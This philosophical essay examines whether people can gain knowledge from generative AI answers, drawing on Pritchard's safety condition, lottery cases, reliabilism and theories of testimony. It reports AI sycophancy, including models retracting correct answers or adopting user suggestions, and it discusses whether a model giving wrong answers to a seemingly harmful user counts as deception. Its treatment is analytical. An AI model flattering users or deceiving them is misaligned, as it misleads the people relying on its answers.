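Pritchard limits this conclusion to people who rely on current generative AI and have no other basis for their belief. Developers may one day fix what makes the technology unsafe. Even now, someone who watches for hallucinations and finds independent support for an answer can have a safe belief, and so knowledge.

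The article came out in August 2026, and it seems no one has published a reply yet. But philosophers have argued about the safety condition for more than two decades, often using lottery examples, and many of their objections apply here.

### Parachutes, lottery tickets and newspapers

Pritchard's main example for the second premise is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. It is statistically reliable, but Pritchard thinks nobody should trust it. On this view, skydivers carry a reserve because with two parachutes they could not easily end up with none that opens. In *AI and Bullshit*, Pritchard (2026) adds the example of an alarm clock that works 99% of the time but occasionally fails for no apparent reason, so nobody should rely on it before an important interview.

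These examples don't clearly separate safety from probability, because 99% is a terrible record for a parachute. Someone who made 100 jumps with it would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. A reserve also improves the odds, because if each parachute independently fails one time in 100, both fail only one time in 10,000.

A better test would be a parachute that fails only if a lottery machine inside it draws one particular number out of a billion. By Pritchard's standard this failure could easily happen, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. Yet it would be quite reasonable to jump with this parachute. So relying on something may require only a low enough risk, even if knowledge requires more.

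In the lottery example, which is about knowledge itself, a woman has one ticket in a fair lottery. After the draw, her only reason for believing that she has lost is the long odds against winning. Most people would say that she doesn't know she has lost, but if she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does. In *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge* (2013), Pritchard sets the odds at a billion to one and accepts that a misprint is more likely than a win. The two beliefs differ in what it would take to make them false. Her belief based on the odds would be false if a few balls had fallen differently. For the newspaper to mislead her, the person entering the numbers would have to make a mistake and several careful copy editors would all have to miss it.

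The comparison works better with the newspaper reader's belief about which number won than with her belief that she lost. She is wrong about having lost only if her ticket won and the newspaper also made a mistake, which is even less likely than winning. If the newspaper misprints one result in a million, her belief about which number won is a thousand times more likely to be false than the other woman's belief, based on the odds, that her ticket lost. Yet the reader seems to know which number won, and the woman who considered only the odds doesn't seem to know that she lost. This supports Pritchard's view that knowledge requires more than a high probability of being right.

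Philosophers usually define safety in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things might have been. The less a world differs from the actual one, the closer it is. According to Pritchard, a belief is safe only if there are no errors in the closest worlds, though progressively more are allowed in remoter ones. Errors in other beliefs that the person might have formed in the same way also count. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether 2 + 2 is 4 or 5 could easily have come to believe that it is 5, so their belief isn't safe even if the coin gives the right answer. The same goes for a model that in effect guesses the product of 17 and 23, since it could easily have produced 381 instead of 391.

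### Is every question at risk?

The third premise is about AI itself, and Pritchard supports it mainly with hallucinations, including invented sources. A system can also describe one picture correctly and get another completely wrong, although the two look identical to a person. Pritchard traces these failures to an indifference to truth in the way generative AI works.

These failures show that AI could easily be wrong about some things. But Nadia's belief is unsafe only if the AI could easily have been wrong when she asked about the Mona Lisa. Earlier evidence, such as the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, suggests that errors are much more likely for obscure facts than for famous ones.

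Whether this difference helps Nadia depends on how broadly we describe the way she formed her belief, and choosing that description is the generality problem. We could describe it as "believing a chatbot" or, more narrowly, as "believing this chatbot about a world-famous painting".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives an example that favours the finer description. A man looks at a pencil on a desk and then slowly walks backwards until it is only a blur that he could easily mistake for a pen. If looking from close up and from far away were the same method, he would not know that there was a pencil even when he stood next to it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, another defender of the safety condition, therefore treats them as different methods, although the man can't tell where one ends and the other begins.

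By the same reasoning, a chatbot's errors about village priests need not make its answers about the Mona Lisa unsafe. Nadia also doesn't need to be able to tell which questions the chatbot handles well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson and Pritchard reject the idea that people must be able to tell which method they are using.

Pritchard doesn't discuss this objection, but the article suggests a likely reply. The parachute's flaw is present every time someone pulls the cord, including the times it opens. Pritchard could say that whatever causes hallucinations is similarly present whenever a model generates an answer. The article also describes false answers as arising "in surprising ways", which would make it hard to identify a set of safe questions.

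The comparison with the parachute holds only if the model comes close to a wrong answer every time, and researchers can partly measure how close it comes. If a model gives 1503 a probability of 60% and 1506 a probability of 35%, it comes close to producing the wrong date. If it gives 1503 a probability of 99.9999%, the comparison is weaker. Surprising errors are a good reason to doubt any list of safe questions, but they don't make every answer unsafe. At most, they prevent Nadia from knowing that her belief is safe, and the safety condition doesn't require her to know that.

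### Newspapers and experts

A standard that excludes AI should not also exclude newspapers and experts, or people would know very little. Pritchard thinks newspapers pass because they take great care to print the right lottery numbers. But even a respected newspaper could easily be wrong about the death toll on the morning after an earthquake. The natural conclusion is that newspapers are safe sources on some subjects and unsafe ones on others, not that they never give knowledge. The same could be true of chatbots.

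Pritchard accepts that experts make mistakes and sometimes lie, but thinks these are very different from hallucinations, because a confused expert is at least trying to give accurate information. Pritchard also argues that an honest person could not easily have asserted falsehoods, because what they assert depends systematically on the truth, even if the connection sometimes fails.

An honest source can still make mistakes. An honest historian with a poor memory for dates might easily say 1505. The doctors in Microsoft's test got most of the hard cases wrong, although they were presumably trying to get them right. A patient who simply accepted a correct diagnosis from one of those doctors could easily have received a wrong one.

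The safety condition concerns how easily a belief could have been false, whatever the reason. If Nadia believes a false date, she is equally wrong whether it came from a historian's confusion or a model's hallucination. The difference between these errors matters to Pritchard's argument only if it means one could have happened more easily than the other. For some questions, a good model may be less likely to be wrong than an honest expert.

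The newspaper example suggests how an AI product could become safer. A misprint requires several people to make mistakes. If a product recalled a date, looked it up separately and gave an answer only when the two dates matched, a false answer would also require more than one mistake. A product that wrote the answer from its parameters and then added links would not have this protection.

### Could a low enough error rate be enough?

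Suppose a model answers Nadia's question correctly, with 1503, in all but one of every million attempts, and answers 1506 in the other. The software chooses tokens partly at random, so a different random number would be enough to produce the wrong answer, just as a few balls falling differently would be enough to make a losing lottery ticket win. If the belief that a ticket will lose is unsafe for that reason, Nadia's belief seems unsafe too, even though the model seems very reliable. Lowering the error rate further would not help unless it reached zero.

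*How to Play the Lottery Safely?* (Zhao, 2020) explains why the safety condition has trouble with small risks. A strong version requires a belief to be true in all nearby possible worlds. This explains why the woman with the ticket doesn't know that she has lost, but, as the philosopher John Greco pointed out, it also excludes ordinary knowledge. Someone who drops a bag down her building's rubbish chute seems to know that it will soon be in the basement, despite a small chance that it will get stuck. A weak version, which requires truth in most nearby worlds, allows her to know this, but it also makes the lottery belief safe.

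Pritchard's version is a compromise that requires a belief to be true in all the closest worlds and in most of the other nearby ones. A world in which the bag gets stuck is supposed to be further away than one in which the ticket wins, because more would have to be different.

Zhao objects with a new lottery case. Lottie picks three numbers, including 13, and believes she will lose because the odds are so long. A few hours later, a chemical effect makes ball 13 swell until it no longer fits through the machine's outlet. Lottie can now win only if someone opens the machine, notices the problem and fixes it before the draw. That possibility is remote, so on Pritchard's account her belief has become safe. Zhao finds it bizarre that everyone who picked 13 and reasoned as Lottie did may now know they will lose, while the other players still don't, even though none of them has learned anything.

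Similarly, a developer can switch off a chatbot's random choice of tokens so that it always picks the most probable one. The chatbot's answer to Nadia would still be 1503, but a different random number could no longer change it. If the random choice was the only thing that made her belief unsafe, this hidden setting would remove the obstacle to her knowing. Hidden facts about a process can matter, as process reliabilists agree, but this setting reduces the risk of error by only one in a million, which seems too little to make the difference between knowing and not knowing.

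According to Zhao, Ernest Sosa accepts the weak version and concludes that people can know from the odds alone that they will lose the lottery. On that version, an AI answer would be safe if the error rate in nearby cases were low enough. Zhao also prefers the weak version but adds a second condition, that the person must not believe error is a nearby possibility. Lottery players fail this condition because they think they could win, so they don't know they will lose.

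On Zhao's account, Nadia could know the date if the chatbot is nearly always right about such questions and she doesn't think it could easily be wrong this time. She could still know it while aware that chatbots sometimes make mistakes, just as people can know things from memory while aware that memory is fallible. The second condition seems to favour naive users, who never suspect an error. Zhao responds to a similar worry about a five-year-old who believes his mother when she says his lottery ticket will lose. Zhao's answer is that the boy doesn't understand lotteries well enough to know this. Similarly, someone who has no idea that chatbots can make things up might not understand them well enough to know that an answer is true.

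The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Williamson's reason to reject any version that allows small risks. If a man is safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else, he is safe from being shot. This would not follow if "safe" meant only that the risk was small, because small risks add up. Suppose Nadia believes 1,000 AI answers, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 63%. If safety allowed small risks, each belief could be safe, but her belief that all 1,000 answers are true would not be.

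A standard that allows no risk of error would rule out almost all knowledge of the future, because almost any belief about the future has some chance of being false. Williamson avoids this problem by denying that safety depends directly on probability, so a possibility can have a small chance of happening without being close. Dodd argues in *Safety, Skepticism, and Lotteries* that any version of safety that explains the lottery case also leads to scepticism, the view that we know little or nothing. Zhao and Baumann conclude in *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* that the problem threatens all current accounts that require a belief to stay true in close possibilities. A one-in-a-million error rate is therefore a weak reason to deny that AI can give knowledge, since a standard strict enough to exclude AI might also rule out knowledge in the rubbish bag case.

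### The same question asked 100 times

Larger error rates are a more serious problem. Suppose a tester asks a model two questions 100 times each, every time in a new conversation. The model dates the Mona Lisa correctly all 100 times. When asked what year a village priest took office, it gives the correct year, 1743, in 70 attempts and other years in 30.

A family historian asks the second question once, gets 1743 and believes it. Her belief is true, but because the model's output is partly random, the same words could easily have got her a false date. If 100 people asked, about 30 would come to believe a false date, with no less reason than the other 70 had for believing the true one. It seems wrong to say that those 70 know the date. Semantic entropy uses this kind of variation to detect likely errors, but the variation is also a reason to doubt that even people who get the right answer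 know it.

The model's perfect score on the first question doesn't prove that Nadia's belief about the Mona Lisa is safe. For one thing, a model that is wrong once in 1,000 attempts would get a perfect score about 90% of the time.

The tester also used the same wording every time, and Nadia might have worded the question differently. In Ding's experiments, reordering the options of multiple-choice questions often changed the content of GPT-4.1's usual answer. Suppose a model always answers 18 of 20 wordings of a question about the Mona Lisa correctly and the other two incorrectly. Repeating one of the 18 would never reveal a mistake. If the other two contain a false date that Nadia never had in mind, her belief may still be safe, but if they differ from her wording only in using "date" instead of "year", she could easily have received a wrong answer.

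The model could have been different too. The company might have updated it that morning, or Nadia might have reached her free usage limit and been given a smaller model. Philosophers disagree about whether such possibilities prevent knowledge. In a case by Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, a man drinks a glass of pure water and believes it is pure. The woman next to him has just won a lottery. If she had lost, as she nearly did, she would have put a tasteless poison in his glass. Neta and Rohrbaugh think he knows the water is pure, although his belief could easily have been false. Pritchard thinks he doesn't know, because he could easily have drunk the poison without noticing.

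Williamson treats drinking pure water and drinking poisoned water as different ways of forming the belief, which could make the near miss irrelevant. Similarly, suppose Nadia used the last of her free allowance on the strong model, and the smaller model would have given her a wrong date without her being able to tell the difference. Pritchard's verdict on the water suggests that she doesn't know the date, but she might know it under Williamson's way of distinguishing methods.

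A model can also give the right answer every time by accident. A chatbot asked for the date of the Mona Lisa could take 1503 from a page about another painting in all 100 attempts. Pritchard describes a similar case, in which a doctor diagnoses a virus from symptoms and antibodies that have other causes, but the patient happens to have just caught that virus. Even if the patient was bound to catch it, the doctor's belief is unsafe, because the same method could easily have produced a false diagnosis if the patient's symptoms or blood had been slightly different. To find such errors, the tester would also have to ask the chatbot about other paintings. If it takes their dates from the wrong pages too, its correct date for the Mona Lisa was luck.

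### If knowledge does not require safety

Without the safety condition, Pritchard's argument loses its first premise and no longer shows that trusting AI can't give knowledge. But another condition would then have to exclude lucky truths. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick developed an older proposal that a belief must be sensitive, meaning the person would not have held it if it had been false.

Nadia's belief probably passes this test. If Leonardo had painted the Mona Lisa in 1506, books and websites would give that date, and a model trained on them would probably give it too. A model with no information about the priest might have guessed 1743 whatever the truth was, so a belief based on that guess would fail the test. The model that gives 1743 in 70 of 100 attempts is a harder case. If the date in the parish records had been 1744, the model might usually have given 1744. The historian's belief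 could then be sensitive even though it could easily have been false.

Pritchard gives another reason to prefer safety over sensitivity. A woman who has noticed her colleague's odd socks all day seems to know that the colleague is still wearing them on the train home. Yet she would believe it even if a thief had just stolen them, so her belief isn't sensitive.

The table compares the safety conditions with process reliabilism, which has none. It assumes that all three answers are true and that the error rates cover all the nearby cases.

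| Condition | Never wrong | Wrong once in 1,000 cases | Wrong in 30 of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True in all nearby cases | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Pritchard's version | Passes | Fails if the error is among the closest cases | Fails |
| True in most nearby cases | Passes | Passes | Fails only if "most" means well over 70% |
| Reliable process | Passes | Passes | Depends on how reliable a process must be |

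Rejecting safety makes the clearest difference for answers that are very rarely wrong. The historian's answer is doubtful on most of these views, and it meets the standards of the weakest ones only if a 30% error rate is acceptable.

The safety condition also applies only to knowledge. On Goldman's account, a belief from a reliable source can be justified even if it isn't safe. If Pritchard is right, Nadia may not know the Mona Lisa's date, but she may still have a true and justified belief about it, which may be all she needs for a caption in a photo album. The historian has a more practical problem. Whatever knowledge requires, she can't tell from a single answer whether it is one of the 70 correct dates or one of the 30 wrong ones.

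## Does a source need beliefs or reasons of its own?

Better training might one day make a chatbot's answers nearly always true and remove Pritchard's worry that they could easily have been false. Some philosophers would still hesitate to call the chatbot a source of knowledge. They object that it has no concern for truth, isn't a speaker who can vouch for anything, and has no reasons for its answers that a user could examine.

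A process reliabilist can first reply to all of these objections that a thermometer has no mind but can still be part of a reliable way of forming beliefs. The objections could still matter if a source without beliefs or reasons of its own is more likely to be wrong.

### The bullshit argument

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for talk by people who don't care whether what they say is true. Unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, a bullshitter ignores it. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who says that a town's people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

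Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in roughly this sense. They distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. If ChatGPT has no intentions, they argue, it does not intend to convey truths, so its output is at least soft bullshit. If it has something like intentions, they argue that these are to produce convincing, human-like text, which is still not a concern for truth.

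Fisher thinks the first half of this argument would apply to too many things. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" and has no concern for truth, but it isn't bullshitting, because it isn't a speaker. To avoid the question of whether a chatbot has attitudes, Fisher looks at its procedures. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Plain next-word prediction fits this definition, but a system that compares its draft with web pages or passes a sum to a calculator does not.

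In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond. It produced a detailed story about a garden party in 1992. A month later, it answered the same question by saying there was no record of such an incident. Fisher wondered whether ChatGPT had started checking its answers, but other users could still get false stories from it.

On Fisher's definition, a system can stop bullshitting without becoming reliable. It only has to make some check, even if its sources are poor and its answers are false. A system that tested every statement and released only the false ones would not be bullshitting. But a model that checks nothing may be right almost every time about national capitals, because the texts it learned from mostly agree on them. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. So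 we can't tell from their argument alone how often a chatbot's answers are false.

### What do retractions show?

To support the charge of indifference, Pritchard cites how generative AI responds to correction. When a user points out that an answer is false, the system usually retracts it at once. A liar would have a motive to defend the lie, and Pritchard argues that such a quick, untroubled retraction doesn't fit honest confusion either. This behavior suggests that accuracy was never a requirement for a good answer.

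Either sycophancy or a concern for truth could produce the same retractions, since an honest witness who learns of a mistake should also withdraw the statement. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would have to challenge correct answers as well as false ones. Suppose a model withdraws 90% of its false answers when challenged. If it also withdraws 90% of its true ones, its retractions don't depend on whether the answers are true. If it withdraws only 10% of its true ones, challenging it is a useful way to find errors, and the model is responding to something connected with the truth.

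Models also differ too much for one description to fit them all. In the sycophancy tests by Shapira and colleagues, a model that followed the truth would have adopted about half of the user's suggestions. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted too many and Claude Opus 5 too few, but neither result shows complete indifference to the truth.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for information about truth inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a simplified copy of it from 30 million components called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. They traced how these features influenced one another, then tested their explanations by strengthening or weakening the same features in the original model.

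Lindsey and colleagues tested a model on Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about. The model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball" when it was merely continuing a text, but when a user asked the same question of the model acting as an assistant, it replied that it could find no definite record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. With a famous name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features linked to known people and known answers suppress them, and the model answers.

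When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, its responses sometimes suggested uncertainty. So these features influence whether the model answers.

The "known answer" features can also activate when the model doesn't have the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features, although the model apparently could not recall any of his papers. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without any intervention when asked about a less famous researcher.

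This particular hallucination looks more like mistaken familiarity than indifference. An expert who recognises a name and overestimates how much she remembers makes a similar mistake. The comparison has limits, because the features respond to whether a subject is familiar, not to whether a particular answer is true. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features a great deal to affect the answers, and strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They think they found only part of the mechanism. Their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

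A model can also contain information about the right answer and still give the wrong one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment with 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku could answer correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, but a feature associated with correct answers was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. Weakening a single feature connected with refusals raised accuracy to 93%. An August 2025 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports a milder example. When the model played a child, its "I don't know" feature became more active, even for a question it could normally answer.

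Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers that could detect errors from models' internal activity. In Artificial Analysis's test, two versions of Gemini 4 declined most of the questions they couldn't answer correctly. A system whose output had no connection with what it had learned could hardly do that. Language models are therefore somewhat sensitive to truth, but truth is only one of several influences on their output.

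### Does indifference make a source unreliable?

Suppose the most convincing answer to 95 out of 100 questions is also the true one. A system that always gives the most convincing answer will be right 95% of the time, perhaps more often than an honest friend with a poor memory. Someone whose only goal is to have true beliefs should then ask the system.

Indifference matters more for where the errors occur. The system answers wrongly in exactly the five cases where something false was more convincing than the truth, so a user will find these errors hard to spot. The friend may pause or admit doubt when mistaken, so the user may be able to reject some of the friend's false answers, but few of the system's.

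A source that is indifferent to truth also needs something outside it to keep it accurate. An honest historian who notices that she has been giving the wrong dates will want to correct them. A model's accuracy depends on its developers' choices, such as whether they reward correct answers or answers that people like. If an update makes the model less accurate, the model may do nothing to fix this. This is a good reason to keep measuring a model's reliability, but not to think that it must be low.

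### A teacher who doesn't believe her lessons

The second objection is that nobody is speaking when an AI generates text. Pritchard distinguishes trusting a person from trusting an object. Both involve reliance, but only a person can betray your trust. You can also rely on people without trusting them, as when you expect a careless tax adviser to do a good job because his boss audits his work.

According to Pritchard, an informant deserves personal trust only if she presents what she believes to be true. On this view, generative AI can't meet the condition because it imitates human reasoning without understanding the language it produces, and so has no beliefs to present. That makes it more like an instrument, such as a thermometer, than a dishonest informant. Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers disagree about whether models understand anything.

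An example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey tests how much belief matters. A creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution well because that is her job. She doesn't believe any of it but keeps this from her pupils. Pritchard thinks a pupil who later found out would feel betrayed, but he accepts that the pupils can and should rely on the information the teacher gives them.

For a reliabilist, the second verdict matters more. The pupils' true beliefs come from a reliable process that runs from biologists' research through the textbook to the teacher's accurate lessons. Lackey's own theory supports this verdict. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) summarises the theory as saying that a hearer can gain knowledge only if the speaker's testimony is reliable, but the speaker doesn't have to know that what she says is true. If the teacher can pass on knowledge without believing her lessons,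 a chatbot's lack of beliefs can't by itself prevent it from doing the same.

The teacher is still a better source than many chatbots in one way. She understands the textbook, would notice if she departed from it, and can tell a pupil when it doesn't answer a question, whereas a language model may make up a plausible answer. But this is a difference in reliability, since it depends on how closely each follows a good source. A chatbot that answered only from the textbook, and declined when the textbook had no answer, would have most of the teacher's advantage without believing anything.

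### Testimony, readings or something else?

Lackey's example doesn't show that a chatbot gives testimony. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) reports Lackey's view that testimony comes only from persons, who have intentions, desires and goals. Freiman finds three common reasons for excluding machines: they don't intend to tell anyone anything; nobody can hold them responsible as rational agents, so people blame the programmer or the user when a computer gives false information; and they can't take part in relationships of trust.

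Whether a chatbot counts as a speaker or an instrument could affect what a user needs before believing its answers. If we are entitled to believe what people tell us by default, as some philosophers hold, we need more to justify trusting an instrument than a speaker. On Ernest Sosa's account, as Iizuka reports it, a thermometer gives justified beliefs only if it is reliable in the situation and the user has some basis for assuming so, such as its past results or someone's recommendation. A user who treats a chatbot as a speaker may believe its answers without looking for such a basis.

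Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that some machines give testimony. Wheeler claims that, on a reliabilist view, the ability to deceive distinguishes a testifier from an instrument. Engineers can design some robots to deceive, so those robots count as testifiers. Wheeler adds that classifying robots this way can have social and legal consequences.

Iizuka reads the criterion as also covering the ability to withhold information when the situation calls for it, and doubted that chatbots like ChatGPT had this ability. The Anthropic experiment complicates this, because the model gave wrong answers when the user seemed dangerous, while a feature inside it still favoured the right ones. But it was right on 48.1% of the two-option questions, which is about chance. A model that was deliberately deceiving users could have chosen the wrong option every time, so the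 result looks more like interference with the model's normal answers than successful deception.

Treating AI answers as instrument readings also has problems. Freiman and Boaz Miller objected to Sosa that no instrument is perfectly accurate. Every clock is slightly wrong, so a person who reads 1:55:06 would never be justified in believing that it is 1:55:06. Iizuka replies that the person normally believes only that it is about 1:55, and that a slightly inaccurate clock can justify this belief. Freiman also worries that theories of instruments deal with pointers and lights, whereas a chatbot produces statements whose content we need to assess.

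Freiman therefore proposes a third kind, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must be a statement, a machine must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and it must seem to the user similar to a human's. This fits Nadia's exchange with the chatbot well without crediting the chatbot with a mind. However, a very inaccurate chatbot could meet all three conditions, so they don't determine when its users' beliefs are justified.

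The example of a recorded train announcement suggests that the label "testimony" may not matter much here. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls an automated message about train times "fake testimony" because it sounds like a person making a statement but isn't. According to Freiman, though, Fricker also thinks that a passenger who learns the voice is automated can have as good a basis as before for believing it. Whether the passenger ends up on the right platform depends on the accuracy of the announcement.

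### Taking an answer at face value

Iizuka suggests classifying beliefs formed from a chatbot's output by how the user treats that output. Users who take an answer at face value treat the chatbot as a testifier. Users who interpret the answer before forming a belief treat the chatbot as an instrument, much as someone who sees 1:55:06 on a clock may conclude that it is about two o'clock. The same person can do both with the same chatbot.

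This distinction is useful to a reliabilist because the two habits can have different success rates. Suppose a chatbot gives the correct year for 70% of obscure paintings and a year within a decade of the correct one for 96%. A user who takes the answers as exact will be right 70% of the time. A user who takes the same answers as approximate, treating "1503" as a sign that the painting dates from around 1500, will be right far more often, though she learns less.

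Users can also improve on a source by filtering its answers. Iizuka gives a simple formula. Let a be the share of the chatbot's answers that are true, and b the probability that the user judges an answer correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The share of true beliefs among those the user forms is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

With a at 60% and b at 90%, this is 0.54/0.58, or about 93%. A poor source could give a discerning user mostly true beliefs. Iizuka left open whether people are that discerning about AI, and later experiments suggest they often are not. In Palod and colleagues' test of explanations, participants judged 54% to 60% of answers correctly. With b at 60%, only 69% of the beliefs users formed from the same chatbot would be true.

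Swapping a and b doesn't change the result. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time gives a user with 60% discernment the same 93%. For most users, finding a more accurate chatbot is probably easier than becoming that much more discerning.

### Reliable transmission and reflective knowledge

The remaining objection is that neither the chatbot nor its user has good reasons for the answer. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) distinguishes beliefs justified by a reliable source from "reflective knowledge", which requires grasping the basis on which people judge a claim to be true. Hila argues that people who lack that grasp must at least consistently assess how reliable their sources are, and that people have a duty to apply these standards in their own areas of competence.

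Hila accepts that language models can meet something like the first standard, because they reliably pass on information that people have already justified. But they have no reflective justification of their own, and Hila holds that only the second standard produces knowledge. People who rely on accurate AI answers without understanding them therefore have reliable information but not knowledge. If whole professions did this, fewer people would be able to justify the information in the first place.

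A reliabilist would reject the claim that knowledge always requires reasons. People know what they had for breakfast without being able to show that their memory is reliable. The source does not need reasons either. Readers can learn from an encyclopedia, although it has no reasons of its own. A reader who assesses the encyclopedia's reliability may also satisfy Hila's fallback requirement. A user could do the same with a chatbot, but this is harder because its reliability varies widely between topics.

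Models also do more than pass on ready-made information. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and contributed to the answer "Austin". Replacing those features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model was combining two facts, though it also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin. A system that diagnoses a new patient must likewise go beyond what anyone has established about that patient. Whether such steps count as having reasons is debatable, but they can lead to true answers that nobody has written down.

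These replies don't resolve Hila's concern about society. A student who copies a correct proof may know that the theorem is true but be unable to prove the next one or find a mistake in a faulty proof. Reliabilists also have reason to care about this, because if nobody can tell good information from bad, developers will eventually be unable to train or test accurate models. But this long-term danger of relying on AI for everything doesn't show that Nadia fails to know a date today.

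### Must the user know how the answer arose?

Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, doubts that ordinary users get justified beliefs from chatbots on either standard. Internalists, who think a belief's justification must be accessible to the believer, would require users or experts they trust to know four things:

1. how the system generated the answer
2. what data or other basis it relied on
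3. that nobody had tampered with the system
4. how to trace the cause of an error

Ordinary users know none of these, and even experts may lack access to a company's model or be unable to explain how it works. Asking the chatbot to explain itself may not help, because it can make up the explanation too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model, and the model could sometimes detect and name the concept. This is some evidence that a model's reports can reflect its internal states, but it is far from showing that a model can dependably explain how it reached an answer.

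The four requirements seem too demanding, because people rarely meet them elsewhere. A patient can't trace how a doctor's brain produced a diagnosis, and few doctors could either. Schneider herself notes that people form reliable beliefs about a cup in their hand without understanding their visual system. Most people seem to trust a thermometer or a doctor because of a good track record, and an internalist could accept the same kind of reason for trusting a chatbot. The user would have to know the chatbot's record on questions like hers, and Schneider warns that after an update, the old record isn't enough to show how good the new version is.

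Schneider also concludes that chatbots fail the reliabilist standard, citing hallucinations, bias and sycophancy. But whether a chatbot is reliable enough depends on how often these flaws lead to false answers on the questions at hand. People also misremember, have biases and flatter one another, and many of their beliefs are still justified. The best models now make far fewer factual errors than the models of 2024 did.

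### Can a chatbot be an authority?

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone if she is more likely to reach the truth by accepting its view than by working the question out herself. People often describe this as believing what the authority believes, which would exclude a chatbot that has no beliefs. A reliabilist can drop the requirement that the authority have beliefs and ask only whether deferring to the chatbot's answers leads to more true beliefs.

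Suppose a user is right about 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions, a chatbot is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

chatbot right, user wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%

user right, chatbot wrong: 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%

The chatbot is right in 27 out of 34 disagreements, or 79%. The user is right 70% of the time if she always keeps her own view and 90% of the time if she always defers to the chatbot. Her reasons for an answer may be sensible, but acting on them makes her less accurate unless she has some sign that the chatbot is mistaken in this case.

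Authority in this sense depends on the person and the subject. A parish historian who is right about 95% of local dates should not defer to a chatbot that is right about 60% of them, although she might defer to it on chemistry. A beginner might do well to defer to it on both, if she has nobody better to ask.

Human authorities also do things that these percentages don't measure. A good doctor notices when a patient has asked the wrong question, explains the options and accepts responsibility for mistakes. Responsibility can make a doctor more reliable, since a doctor who must answer for errors has a reason to avoid them. Companies that sell chatbots could face similar pressure if courts or customers held them responsible for false answers. The chatbots' answers could then become more accurate even if the chatbots themselves felt no responsibility.

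## When does checking turn an AI answer into knowledge?

If Nadia confirms the chatbot's date for the Mona Lisa in a museum catalogue, even Pritchard allows that she may know the date. Her belief then comes from a process that includes the chatbot, the catalogue and her decision to believe only a date that appears in both. That process can be much more reliable than the chatbot alone.

In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) builds a reliabilist account of scientific knowledge on a similar idea. Rathkopf thinks that any generative model with complex outputs will sometimes hallucinate. For example, there are about 10^130 possible protein sequences of 100 amino acids, and no training data could show a model how to get all of them right. But scientists draw their conclusions from a workflow that combines the model with procedures for handling its errors, rather than from the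 model's raw output, and Rathkopf argues that we should judge the reliability of the whole workflow.

A workflow can filter hallucinations, removing them before anyone uses them. It can also qualify them by marking which parts of an output deserve less trust or by presenting the output so that one error has little effect.

### AlphaFold and SEEDS

AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the molecules they interact with. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a structure remains. Some stretches of protein, called disordered regions, have no stable shape, but the developers found that the model could generate neat, compact shapes for them.

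They reduced the problem by also training AlphaFold 3 on the predictions of another model, which represented disordered regions as loose loops. That did not eliminate it, so they also had the system generate many candidate structures and rank them. The network's confidence head learned to predict how far a candidate would differ from structures measured in experiments. The ranking also penalises candidates in which atoms from different chains overlap too much, and favours those that leave more of the protein exposed to the surrounding liquid, as disordered regions usually are. The user receives the top candidate with a confidence score for the area around each atom, and can treat low-scoring stretches with caution.

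The developers tested these procedures on data that they had not used to train the model. The more candidates the system generated, the more accurate the top-ranked one was, and low scores identified disordered regions. However, the confidence head is part of the network it checks. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites work by Terwilliger and colleagues showing that even high-confidence AlphaFold predictions contain errors that the scores don't reflect. It also cites an analysis of 74 structures from one family of receptors, in which AlphaFold 3 got the receptors' overall shape right but often misplaced the smaller molecules that bind to them. A biologist might therefore learn a receptor's shape from AlphaFold, but a drug designer who needs the binding position should wait for an experiment.

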